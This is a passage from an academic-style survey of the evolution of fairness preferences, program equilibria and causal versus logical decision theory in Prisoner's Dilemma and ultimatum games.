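Koliofotis defends Frank by arguing that an emotion can cause both the honest behaviour and the visible sign. If the guilt that stops people from cheating also makes them blush, evolution can't easily remove the guilt and keep the blush. This would explain why mimics are rare, provided that no other mechanism can produce a convincing sign. Koliofotis acknowledges that whether this is true of any human expression is an open empirical question. Natural selection might also improve the ability to deceive alongside the ability to detect deception. *Mindreading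 and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* raises the possibility of an arms race in which neither ability gains a lasting advantage.

### Can people predict who will cooperate?

In 1993, Frank, Gilovich and Regan tested whether people could recognize cooperators. They had 99 students talk for half an hour in groups of three before playing Prisoner's Dilemmas with each other. The students knew the games would follow, so those who planned to defect had a reason to seem cooperative. Each student then predicted what the other two would do, and their predictions were better than chance.

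*We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) combined this experiment with five others of the same kind. Brosig's 2002 study had 143 participants, who talked in pairs for ten minutes. Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt's 2012 study had 158, who also talked for ten minutes. Sparks and colleagues ran the other three themselves, with 60, 84 and 158 participants.

They measured accuracy by an odds ratio, which is the odds that people predicted cooperation from partners who then cooperated, divided by the odds that they predicted it from partners who then defected. A ratio of 1 means that predictions were no better than chance. The ratio was 0.90 in their first experiment, so people showed no ability to predict. It was 2.19 and 4.00 in their other two experiments, and 2.58 in Brosig's data. The ratio across all six studies was 2.19 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.34 to 3.57).

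The highest of these ratios comes from an experiment in which participants eventually learned what their partners had done. This gave them more incentive to protect their reputations, though Sparks and colleagues saw no obvious reason why it should make predictions more accurate. Without that experiment, the combined ratio falls only to 1.99. Sparks and colleagues also left out people who openly promised to defect, whom their partners always identified correctly, so the ratios describe the harder cases. The experiment that found no effect had the largest groups, of three or four people, which gave participants less chance to get to know each other.

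A ratio of 2.19 means that people predict somewhat better than chance. Suppose half of all partners cooperate, and people predict cooperation for 60 per cent of the cooperators. They would then predict it for about 41 per cent of the defectors and be right about 60 per cent of the time. Participants in the experiments also predicted cooperation too often.

This is not enough evidence for the agent with weights of 0.6. A favourable prediction multiplies the odds that a partner will cooperate by less than 2.19, so to reach the threshold of 0.8, the agent must have put the chance of cooperation at about 65 per cent or more before meeting its partner.

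### Prediction without profit

Cooperators may not earn more than selfish people even if they can predict others' choices accurately. Fehr and Fischbacher (2005), in *Altruists with Green Beards*, found that subjects predicted each other's choices better than chance, yet selfish subjects earned more than conditional cooperators, who cooperate if they expect others to do the same. They concluded that evolution would favour the selfish subjects and that the experiments therefore do not support Frank's explanation.

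The sequential game shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 30 per cent of second movers are fair, so a selfish first mover cooperates only with those who seem trustworthy. Suppose also that, as in the example above, 60 per cent of fair second movers and 41 per cent of selfish ones seem trustworthy. A fair second mover then averages 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = $2.20, and a selfish one averages 0.41 × 5 + 0.59 × 1 = $2.64. The fair player is trusted more often, but being trusted adds only $2 to its payoff, compared with $4 for the selfish player. With these payoffs, the fair player earns more only if first movers trust it more than twice as often as they trust a selfish player.

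The comparison of earnings matters by Frank's own standard. In *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) proposes that economists may add a taste to a model of self-interest only if they can plausibly show that it doesn't hamper people in competing for resources. Guilt meets this standard when first movers know the second mover's type. When first movers can detect the type only as well as people in these experiments could, a taste for fairness will usually fail the standard, at least with these payoffs and partners who won't meet again.

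### Whether this is still a Prisoner's Dilemma

One remaining objection is that giving players a concern for fairness replaces the dilemma with a different game. The British economist Ken Binmore has argued this at length. Like Samuelson, he takes the numbers in a game's table to record what a player would choose. We ask the player what it would do if it knew the other would cooperate, and what it would do if it knew the other would defect. If it would defect in both cases, we give defecting the higher number in each, which makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. Saying that a rational player might still cooperate would contradict the answers we used to set the numbers.

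The agent with weights of 0.6 values mutual cooperation at 3 and exploiting a cooperator at 2, so it prefers to cooperate with a cooperator. When two such agents meet, their utilities make the game what Amartya Sen called an assurance game, which has the same structure as a stag hunt. Each player wants to cooperate as long as it is sure enough that the other will. When a fair agent meets a selfish one, only the selfish agent has the preferences of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

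Binmore is right that fairness can't make cooperation rational in a true Prisoner's Dilemma. But fair agents can still earn more than selfish ones under the same rules and dollar payoffs, however they feel about the results. A fair second mover earns $3 and a selfish one earns $1, provided that the first mover knows which type it faces. The fair agent earns more because it prefers to return cooperation, and a first mover who knows this can safely cooperate.

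Sen also observed that two people with Prisoner's Dilemma preferences will cooperate if both act as though they had assurance-game preferences and each trusts the other to do so. Both then do better, even by their actual preferences, than if both defected. Sen distinguished sympathy, which makes other people's fortunes affect one's own welfare, from commitment, which leads a person to choose something other than what is best for their own welfare. The Fehr–Schmidt formula resembles sympathy because it includes concern about other people's payoffs in the agent's utility, whereas a committed person's utility may include no such concern.

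Binmore's interpretation rules out this distinction, because anyone who reliably cooperates with cooperators reveals assurance preferences. Sen's account lets us say that the same person gained by choosing against their preferences. This case, like that of the responder who refuses $2 as a matter of policy, makes sense only if what people want can differ from what their choices suggest they want.

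Most readers care about other people, so they find it hard to imagine the dilemma as the table describes it. In a 2008 post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to remove this concern for the other player with what he called the true Prisoner's Dilemma. Humans who want to save as many lives as possible face an agent that cares only about making paperclips and stands to gain a few more. Few readers would feel guilty about getting ahead of such an opponent, so the human side really does prefer to defect, whatever the other side does.

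*Conceptual problems with utility functions* argues that even this example may not be a true dilemma. According to the post, Yudkowsky still seemed drawn to cooperation by symmetry and hope, which are human values too. People are supposed to use their values to resolve a dilemma, the post argues, but the utilities in the table are supposed to include all those values already.

A commenter objected that some people really are that selfish, and that others can come to care almost nothing for their opponent. The commenter also argued that simple games are worth studying for what they teach about complicated ones, even if nobody plays them in pure form, and that defecting is the right choice in the true dilemma if one player's decision cannot affect the other's. The author answered that Yudkowsky recommends cooperating when the two decisions are logically correlated, whether or not one causes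 the other. This would apply even to two selfish players who feel no guilt, such as exact copies of the same agent.

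## One set of values across several games

An agent has the same values in every game it plays, including games in which they only cost it money. For example, an agent whose guilt makes it trustworthy as the second mover in a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma also feels guilt in other games.

### The dictator game

In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of 1 and the other has no say. A selfish dictator keeps all of it. A dictator with a guilt weight of 0.6 prefers an equal split, so it gives half away and earns 1/2 less than a selfish one. The gift brings no return because the recipient cannot refuse and the two never meet again.

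Take an agent with an envy weight of 1 and a guilt weight of 0.6, and suppose that its opponents are selfish and know its values. When it responds to an ultimatum offer, it gets 1/3 and a selfish responder would get nothing. When it is the dictator, it gets 1/2 less than a selfish dictator. If these are its only roles and it is the responder in a share λ of its games, it breaks even when

λ/3 = (1 − λ)/2, which gives λ = 0.6.

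Over ten games, the agent gains 2 from six ultimatum offers and loses 2 in four turns as dictator, so it breaks even. More envy makes the ultimatum offers only slightly more valuable. With an envy weight of 4, the agent still has to be the responder in 53 per cent of its games to break even, and that share stays above half however envious the agent is.

There is no break-even point if the agent makes ultimatum offers as often as it receives them. It also gives away half as proposer, so it earns 1/6 less than a selfish agent over each pair of ultimatum games, and every turn as dictator adds to the loss. With a guilt weight of 0.4, it would keep everything as proposer and as dictator and still collect its third as responder. It would therefore earn more than a selfish agent in any mixture that included some ultimatum offers.

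### One aversion for both games

If types that earn more also spread, we might expect envy to survive and guilt to disappear. Güth and Napel (2005) examined whether this happens in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*. They objected that most models of evolving tastes use a single game. They compared this to studying a virus in a monoculture, where a strain that would have no chance in a natural ecosystem may take over.

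In their model, members of a large population meet at random in pairs. Each pair plays the ultimatum game with probability λ and the dictator game otherwise, with one player chosen at random to divide the money. As in Güth and Yaari's model, players see each other's values, and values that earn their holders more money become more common.

A single number, *i*, measures how much an agent dislikes inequality. A receiver who is behind by *d* loses *i*√*d* in utility, and therefore accepts any share of at least *i*√(*i*² + 1) − *i*². Güth and Napel tried two formulas for the player who divides the money. In one, the loss from being ahead by *d* is also *i*√*d*, so each increase in the lead hurts less than the one before. In the other, the loss is *id*²/4, so each increase hurts more.

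The paper first considers each game alone. In the dictator game, selection removes any aversion strong enough to produce a gift. In the ultimatum game, the result depends on the formula. With the square root, aversion settles at about 0.35 and proposers offer a quarter of the sum. A more averse agent would get slightly better offers as responder, but as proposer it would jump to offering half. The squared formula produces no such jump, so aversion keeps growing and offers approach one half.

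Agents that can hold a separate aversion to inequality for each game end up demanding a good share in the ultimatum game and giving nothing in the dictator game. The outcome is similar if dislike of being behind and dislike of being ahead evolve separately, because the first becomes strong and the second stays too weak to affect their choices.

Güth and Napel thought it reminiscent of schizophrenia to care so much about equality in one game and not at all in the other. They therefore gave each agent the same level of inequality aversion in both games. The agents know which game they are playing but can't change their values to suit it. With the square-root formula, proposers still offer a quarter and dictators still keep everything, whatever the mixture of games.

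With the squared formula, the effect of raising *i* on average earnings depends on the mix of games. Dictators start to give when *i* passes 1. Just above that level, raising *i* by 0.01 increases an agent's average earnings by about 0.0006 per ultimatum game and lowers them by 0.0025 per dictator game. The change raises average earnings overall only if ultimatum games make up more than 80.5 per cent of the total, or about four for every dictator game. The formulas give the following results.

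| Ultimatum games as a share of all games | Aversion that evolves | Ultimatum offer | Dictator's gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 80.5% | 1 | 41% | 0 |
| 83% | 2 | 47% | 25% |
| 87% | 3 | 49% | 33% |
| 91% | 5 | 50% | 40% |

Dictators in the lower rows give to people who can do nothing in return, so they earn less in those games. Their generosity persists because the same aversion to unfairness gets them better offers in ultimatum games.

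In a population where everyone has an aversion of 1, each agent averages 1/2 per game, the same as in a population of selfish agents. A lone selfish agent among them would average only 0.29 per ultimatum game, because it would keep 59 per cent as proposer and get nothing as responder. Each averse agent therefore earns more than a selfish one would in its place.

Guilt can also directly raise a player's earnings. Güth and Napel added a three-player ultimatum game in which the proposer divides a sum among itself, a responder and a third player with no say. A responder with a little guilt is uncomfortable getting more than the third player, so the proposer has to offer it more to get it to accept. This works only while the guilt is too weak to make the responder want a share for the third player. When agents play a mixture of all three games, and guilt can evolve separately from dislike of being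 behind, guilt evolves to the highest level at which dictators still give nothing. The proposer and responder then split the money equally, and the third player gets nothing.

Playing more kinds of game need not hurt a fair-minded agent if its partners can respond to it. McAvoy and colleagues also tried their learners in a harmony game, where a player does better by cooperating whatever its partner does. Mutual cooperation gave each player 1, while a lone cooperator got 2 and its partner got 0.5. Two selfish learners nearly always settled on mutual cooperation. When one learner was fair-minded, the pair nearly always learned to take turns cooperating alone, and each averaged 1.25.

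### Repaying kindness instead of disliking inequality

An agent that dislikes inequality as such will also dislike it in the dictator game. An agent that wants to repay good and bad treatment may not mind it there, because the recipient has done nothing to it. Experiments suggest that people care about how they are treated. *Reciprocity* (Berninghaus, Korth and Napel, 2006) describes an experiment by Falk and colleagues in which proposers could offer either 20 per cent or one alternative. Responders refused the 20 per cent most often when the alternative was an equal split and least often when the alternative was to offer nothing. Some refused even then, which suggests they also minded the inequality.

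Berninghaus and colleagues used the same two games and again let players know each other's preferences. Each agent now has two weights, which stay the same in both games and both roles. The reciprocity weight, ρ, measures how much the agent wants to repay kindness and unkindness. The equity weight, ε, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much an unequal result still matters to the agent when nobody intended it.

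In the ultimatum game, only ρ matters. A responder accepts an offer *c* below one half with probability

*c* / [ρ(1 − 2*c*)(1 − *c*)],

or with certainty if this exceeds 1. With ρ = 4, the responder accepts an offer of 20 per cent only about one time in ten, but always accepts 41 per cent, so a selfish proposer offers 41 per cent. A higher ρ brings better offers, and selection raises it to the highest level that the model allows.

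In the dictator game, an agent gives away ½(1 − 1/(ερ)) if ερ is above 1, and otherwise nothing. With ρ = 4, it gives a quarter when ε is 0.5 and nothing when ε is 0.25 or below. The reciprocity weight can therefore rise without limit and without costing dictators any money, provided that the equity weight falls enough to keep ερ at or below 1. Agents evolve a strong preference for reciprocity and almost no interest in equity. In any mixture of the two games, ultimatum offers come close to one half and dictators keep everything.

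These agents have the same values in every game but behave as if their values differed, because they have something to repay in only one of the games. Berninghaus and colleagues doubted that real preferences are so adaptable, so they also tried setting a minimum for ε. With a minimum of 0.25, ρ stops at 4, offers stay at 41 per cent and dictators still give nothing as long as fewer than about 89 per cent of games are ultimatum games. Above that share, ρ rises to its maximum and players divide the money almost equally in both games.

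In both papers, people do well when they can refuse and usually get nothing when they can't. The agents' generosity depends at least as much on the details of the utility function as on the mixture of games. Güth and Napel's two formulas predict ultimatum offers of 25 and 41 per cent over most of the range, and the model gives no reason to prefer either one.

### Visible values in general

Both models rely on players observing each other's values. The researchers say this need not happen every time, but Güth and Napel accept that their conclusions would change if values were entirely private. Several theorems show how much results depend on observability in games generally.

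*What to Maximize If You Must* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007) proves a broad result for agents whose values are visible to others. It considers families of preferences that depart from material self-interest to varying degrees. In almost every game, and for almost every such family, some departure earns an agent more money by changing how other players act. If higher earners spread, the population therefore doesn't become purely selfish. A companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, studies the general conditions for such results and how the distribution of preferences changes over time.

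This theorem isn't specific to fairness, because the profitable departure may be generosity in one game and spite in another. In the dictator game, no departure is profitable, because the recipient has no way to act differently.

In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) allowed every possible preference and let random pairs play a two-player game. They proved that if players see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give the population a higher average payoff. Suppose two players each get 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B and nothing if they choose differently. If everyone plays B, newcomers can enter who play A with each other and B with everyone else. The newcomers spread because they earn 2 when they meet each other and 1 otherwise, while the original players always earn 1.

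Efficiency in this sense is not fairness, since even very unequal ultimatum offers waste nothing if responders accept them.

### Hidden values

When players know how common each type is but not which type they are facing, selfishness does much better. In *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001) studied finite populations whose members interact in smaller groups. They found that when types are hidden and each group is small relative to the population, only selfish preferences survive in a large class of environments. Groups were not relatively small in the populations where Huck and Oechssler's refusers could spread, because a pair was a substantial part of the population. The working-paper version adds that when types are visible, plausible preferences that take account of other people's payoffs can displace selfish ones, sometimes from any starting mixture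 if the groups are large enough.

Ely and Yilankaya (2001), in *Nash Equilibrium and the Evolution of Preferences*, allowed all possible preferences over a finite set of outcomes in an infinite population. They found that preferences survive only if they lead to a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs. This restricts behavior more than preferences. It rules out cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and giving in the dictator game, but not equal splits in the ultimatum game, which can be Nash equilibria even between selfish players.

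Dekel and his coauthors reached the same conclusion for hidden preferences and also proved a partial converse, that any strict Nash equilibrium is stable. In a strict Nash equilibrium, any player who deviates alone earns strictly less. In the game with A and B, a population that always plays B can therefore last if nobody can recognize the newcomers.

Dekel and his coauthors found that even a very small chance of recognizing another player's preferences can destabilize an inefficient strict equilibrium. In their model, a player who learns anything about the other's preferences learns them perfectly. Pardo (2017), by contrast, considered signals that may arrive often but reveal almost nothing, and showed in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* that every strict equilibrium then remains stable.

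### Meeting one's own kind

All these results for hidden values assume that a rare type meets its own kind no more often than it would by chance. Alger and Weibull's *Homo Moralis* (2013) keeps values hidden but drops that assumption. Relatives, neighbours and members of the same profession meet each other more often than they would by chance, and they may have acquired their values from the same source. The index of assortativity, σ, is roughly the probability that a member of a very rare type meets another of that type. It is zero under random matching and 1/2 between siblings who each take their values from one parent chosen at random.

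Let π(*x*, *y*) be the material payoff from playing *x* against *y*. The type that Alger and Weibull call *homo moralis* has the utility

U = (1 − κ) · π(*x*, *y*) + κ · π(*x*, *x*).

The first term is the agent's own payoff. The second is the payoff it would get if the other player acted as it does, so κ measures how much the agent cares about doing what would be best if everyone did it. Unlike a fairness-valuing agent, it does not compare its payoff with anyone else's.

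They prove that the type with κ = σ resists every rare newcomer who behaves differently, provided that its best reply to its own behaviour is unique. If newcomers can have any preferences, including a commitment to one fixed strategy, they can invade any type that has a single settled way of playing different from that of the κ = σ type. Under random matching σ is zero, so the stable type is selfish.

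In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0, *homo moralis* always defects if κ is 1/4 or less and always cooperates if κ is 2/3 or more. In between, it cooperates with probability (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ). Siblings, for whom σ is 1/2, should therefore cooperate two thirds of the time, earning about $2.56 each, while selfish siblings would defect and earn $1 each.

Selfish siblings are vulnerable if a few agents who always cooperate appear among them. Half the time such an agent meets another cooperator and gets $3, and half the time it meets a defector and gets nothing. It averages $1.50, more than the selfish agents' $1. Each cooperator would earn more by defecting against the same partners, averaging $3 (half of $5 plus half of $1), but the cooperating type still spreads because its members meet cooperators more often than selfish agents do.

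Ordinary social ties may not create enough assortativity for cooperation. In Alger and Weibull's example, new teaching on business ethics influences 40 students in a class of 100, and each graduate has an even chance of going into business with a classmate. The index of assortativity is then about 0.2, which is below the 1/4 needed in the dilemma above, so these partners would still defect.

*Homo moralis* may also give money away. Suppose chance gives one player $9 and the other $1, and the rich player may transfer any amount. Suppose also that payoffs rise with the logarithm of wealth, so an extra dollar is worth less the more a player has. A rich player with κ = 1/2 then gives $2.33, and one with κ = 1 gives $4, leaving each player with $5. Before the players know who will be rich, a sharing rule insures them against being poor. If an extra dollar were worth the same however much a player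 had, a rich player with κ below 1 would give nothing.

Alger and Weibull argue that people who can tell the games apart should acquire a different weight κ for each, equal to that interaction's assortativity. They would then be highly moral with relatives and nearly selfish in a market. If they can recognize each other's groups, they may also be moral within their own group and selfish towards outsiders. An agent forced to use one weight in every game would face the same kind of compromise as Güth and Napel's agents.

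Agents in these models don't choose their partners. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that this makes the models incomplete, since preferences also determine whom people pair up with. When agents can choose, preferences that combine efficient play with a liking for one's own kind can persist, because agents who hold them pair up with each other. If preferences are hidden, this sorting is harder and the liking for one's own kind has to be stronger.

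## The Prisoner's Dilemma between copies and between open programs

Suppose a selfish agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, again for payoffs of $5, $3, $1 and $0. Both players know they are copies, and they cannot communicate. Because they reason identically, they will either both cooperate or both defect. People hardly ever face this situation themselves, but Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* that people copy software all the time, and two owners might each send a copy of the same program to act for them.

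### What each copy calculates

A causal agent treats the probability *p* that its copy will cooperate as fixed, just as it would with a psychological twin. Cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*p*, so the agent defects, its copy does the same, and each gets $1. *Decision Theories* notes that the agent defects even if it can prove that the two decisions will be identical.

An agent following a logical decision theory instead asks which output of its algorithm would have the best result, as Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* puts it. Both players here run the same algorithm, so either both cooperate and get $3 each, or both defect and get $1 each. The agent never considers getting $5, because no output of the algorithm makes one copy defect and the other cooperate. Both copies therefore cooperate, since $3 is better than $1.

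The causal and functional agents want the same thing and know the same facts, but they disagree about what a choice changes. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe this disagreement using two identical players produced from the same source code. A causal agent thinks of a different choice as a physical change to the result in one machine, which leaves the twin as it was. A functional agent thinks of it as a logical change to what the code produces wherever it runs, which changes both players.

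An evidential agent also cooperates with its copy, as it does with a twin. But evidential and logical agents choose differently when an act is only a symptom of a condition and doesn't cause it. Arbital's example is a parasite that makes infected people fonder of cats. Petting a cat gives $1 worth of pleasure and can't infect anyone, but an observer who sees someone pet the cat raises their estimate of the chance that the person is infected from 10 to 20 per cent. If being healthy is worth $100, an evidential agent gives up the $1 to avoid at least $10 worth of bad news. Causal and logical agents both pet the cat, because the infection doesn't depend on the act or on the output of the agent's algorithm. Defenders of evidential theory reply that real cases with this structure would have to be very unusual.

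Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, and updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed, also assess whole policies instead of single acts. Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent. The small one holds $1,000, and the predictor puts $1 million in the large one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone upon seeing it full. An evidential agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since its choice is no longer evidence about what they contain. A functional agent takes only the large box, because agents whose decision procedure leads them to do so usually find the million, while others usually find only $1,000.

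A logical agent can cooperate without being certain that its opponent is a copy. Suppose the opponent runs the agent's own algorithm with probability *s* and otherwise always defects. Cooperating is then worth 3*s* to the agent and defecting is worth 1, so it cooperates if *s* is above one third. The fairness-valuing agent with envy and guilt weights of 0.6 needed a probability of 0.8 that its opponent would cooperate.

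### Programs that read each other

Programs can cooperate because they are copies of each other, or because they have read each other's source code. In a program game, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses whether to cooperate or defect. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs such that neither player could earn more by submitting a different one. This is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs.

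The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two players who both submit it get $3 each. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the deviator gets $1 at most. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, although it isn't one when players choose acts directly. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. According to *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), the idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper and goes back at least to work by McAfee in 1984.

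The program is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) observes that if one player adds a comment to the code, the two versions will defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

Mihály Bárász and colleagues found a more robust method in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Their programs look for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and cooperate only if they find one. It isn't obvious what two such programs do against each other, because proving that the other will cooperate seems to require proving that the other can find its own proof, and so on forever.

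A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets around this. If a formal proof system can describe its own proofs, and can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, making the statement true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both programs cooperate. Each program finds the proof and cooperates.

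Two programs written by different people can cooperate in this way as long as each can find the proof it needs. A program that always defects can't exploit them, since a sound proof system never proves that a defector cooperates. The basic version cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gives up the extra $2 it could have taken by defecting. Bárász and colleagues also describe a more cautious program that cooperates with its own kind but defects against unconditional cooperators.

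Real computers can't search through proofs of every length, so a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", examines only proofs up to a fixed length. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies of it cooperate if that length is great enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) wrote the theory out in a form that a computer can check, and settled what happens when DupocBot meets its opposite, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects.

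A program can also run its opponent's code to see what the opponent does, but if both programs do this, neither ever finishes. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids this by cooperating without simulating its opponent 1 per cent of the time. The rest of the time, it simulates its opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent did. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates without simulating, which takes about 100 levels on average. That choice passes back up the chain, and both programs cooperate. Against this program, a program that always defected would average 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = $1.04, while a program that always cooperated would get $3.

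*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that the players' programs cooperate even when one uses proofs and the other uses simulation, and that such a mixed pair can also be in equilibrium.

All of this assumes that players see each other's code in full. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) note that outside such games, agents usually have some information about each other, but seldom that much. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, each player sees only a number that measures how different the two programs are, and players can sustain cooperation by cooperating with programs that are similar enough. Duclaux and colleagues generalize further by giving each program a set of probabilities for what its opponent might be. If these probabilities are the same whoever the opponent is, the game is the ordinary dilemma. In the experiments,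 more transparency increased both the cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the cooperation that emerged when higher-earning programs became more common.

### Whether a causal agent would submit these programs

A selfish causal agent would submit any of these programs if it expected the other player to submit a suitable partner, because the code one player submits physically affects what the other player's program does. If the agent knows that the other player is submitting the copy-testing program, it gets $3 by submitting the same program, which causes the other to cooperate, and at most $1 by submitting any other. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, makes this point against the belief that cooperation between programs requires a new decision theory.

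The same reasoning applies to people with unselfish aims. In an example from Conitzer and Oesterheld, two charitable funds have $10,000 each. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning up its own town at 3. If both spend locally, each fund gets 30,000 units by its own values, and if both spend on the climate, each gets 40,000. A fund that spends locally while the other spends on the climate gets 50,000, and the other gets 20,000. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma between two altruists. They can get 40,000 each by both submitting programs that give to the climate only if the other's program does.

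A causal agent that already faces its copy is too late to influence the other player. If it could rewrite itself to cooperate before anyone made the copy, the copy would have the same change, and the agent's earnings would rise from $1 to $3. *Decision Theories* argues that a causal agent who expected such games would turn itself into something close to a logical agent. The new version would still disregard any copies or predictions made before the change.

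A commenter on DiGiovanni's post took this as a concession, because logical agents seem to have the advantage if causal agents do well only by committing to act like them. DiGiovanni replied that the two still differ when the agent has had no chance to commit. Suppose a predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so a causal agent would commit to it if it could. But if the agent first hears of the arrangement after the coin has landed tails, a causal agent keeps its $100, while an updateless agent pays. DiGiovanni expects selection to work against paying in truly isolated cases like this, while the commenter expects agents to meet such offers often enough for a general policy of paying to be profitable.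 Who is right depends on how often agents are predicted before they can commit, and neither offers data on that.

Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the theory of program games assumes the people who choose the programs are rational, and doesn't explain how a program could work out for itself that it should cooperate. The theory also leaves open how those people came to be rational.

### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

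People can't hand over their source code, but the philosopher David Gauthier thought they could do something similar. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he contrasted two kinds of selfish people. Straightforward maximizers always do what benefits them most, given what others do. Constrained maximizers cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even though they could gain by cheating, and defect against everyone else. They don't care about fairness or the other player, and have adopted this disposition because people who have it receive offers of cooperation that others don't.

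Gauthier's constrained maximizer falls between the causal agent and the logical one. It chooses a disposition because of the effects of having it, as a causal agent might, but then acts on that disposition even when it would gain more by cheating. Gauthier held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is also rational to act on it.

He accepted that people aren't transparent and worked out how well they would have to recognize each other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the probability that two of them recognize each other and cooperate, and *q* the probability that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for its own kind and gets exploited. In all other meetings both players defect. With the payoffs used here, a constrained maximizer averages

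1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*,

because recognition adds $2 and being exploited costs $1. A straightforward maximizer averages 1 + 4*rq*, because each successful deception adds $4. The constrained maximizer earns more if

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*).

*p* must be more than 2.5 times *q* if half the population is constrained, and more than 6.5 times *q* if only a tenth is. Even when nearly everyone is constrained, *p* must be more than twice *q*. The experiments on predicting cooperation after a short conversation did not reach even that ratio. If people trusted 60 per cent of cooperators and 41 per cent of defectors, *p* would be at most about 1.5 times *q*, and less if both partners had to recognize each other.

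Ken Binmore objected that Gauthier assumes visible dispositions instead of explaining them. People would profit most by looking constrained and then cheating, which is the problem that mimics pose for Frank's model. Anyone who claims that people can't do this has to explain what binds them to their disposition and what makes it visible. If such a mechanism exists, Binmore would include it in the rules of the game, and cooperation would then be an equilibrium between ordinary maximizers.

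Program games illustrate his point. Under their rules, a program can't change after its owner submits it, and the opponent reads the true code. With both rules in place, causal players can cooperate without any new account of rationality. Frank's answer for human beings was that emotions bind people and show on their faces, but this relies on the agent's feelings, where Gauthier wanted to rely on reason.

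### One causal agent among 99 logical agents

Wei Dai proposed a case in which logical agents do worse than a causal one. In a tournament of one causal agent and 99 logical agents, each agent plays a single Prisoner's Dilemma against every other agent. They all know how many agents of each type are playing, but they can't tell which type an opponent is.

Since the logical agents all run the same algorithm and can't tell their opponents apart, they all make the same choice in every game. If they cooperate, each gets $3 from each of the 98 others and nothing from the causal agent, or $294 in total. If they defect, each gets $1 from each of its 99 opponents, or $99 in total. So they cooperate. The causal agent defects against all 99 of them and gets $5 from each, or $495 in total.

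If the players could recognize each other, the logical agents would cooperate among themselves and defect against the causal agent.

| | Each logical agent | The causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Players can tell types apart | $295 | $99 |
| Players can't tell types apart | $294 | $495 |

When the agents' types are hidden, each logical agent gets only $1 less and the causal agent gets $396 more. Fair agents who cooperated with strangers in the Prisoner's Dilemma were in the same position.

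Causal agents would also spread if types multiplied according to their earnings. With 50 of each type, a logical agent earns $147 and a causal one $299. The logical agents keep cooperating until about two thirds of the group is causal, after which everyone defects and earns $99. They could defect sooner to discourage people from making causal agents, but that would help only if new agents come from someone who responds to such threats, rather than from random mutation.

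Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, replies by imagining an additional logical agent whose algorithm differs just enough from the others' that its choices aren't correlated with theirs. It would defect and earn as much as the causal agent, and it would still do better in Newcomb's problem. The causal agent therefore gains from being different from the majority, and causal reasoning is only one way to be different. This seems right, but few agents can gain this way at once. If every agent had its own variant, no agent's choice would be correlated with any other's, and all of them would defect.

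The other reply is that the tournament isn't a fair test. Yudkowsky compares it to a case where agents find a $20 bill in the street, and a predictor has already bombed an orphanage if the logical algorithm's output is to pick the bill up. The two agents have different options because the orphanage's fate depends only on the logical agent's choice, yet the causal agent picks up the bill and thinks the logical agent foolish for leaving it. Likewise, 98 players in the tournament mirror whatever a logical agent does, while none mirror the causal agent.

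Yudkowsky concedes that this reply doesn't defend everything advocates of logical theories had claimed. They had said that their agents do well in every fair problem where causal agents do well, and in others too. The orphanage example is enough to refute that general claim, since a causal agent considers the problem fair and gets more. He also grants that the tournament seems a fairly natural situation.

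A reader objected that the logical agents aren't losing, because they would earn far less if they defected. They would if they all defected together, but the same-seat comparison changes only one player. A causal agent that replaced one of the 99 logical agents would earn $5 against each of the remaining 98 and $1 against the other causal agent, for a total of $491 instead of $294. Defenders of the logical agent think this comparison is unfair because the agent could never have defected alone.

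### Objections to functional decision theory

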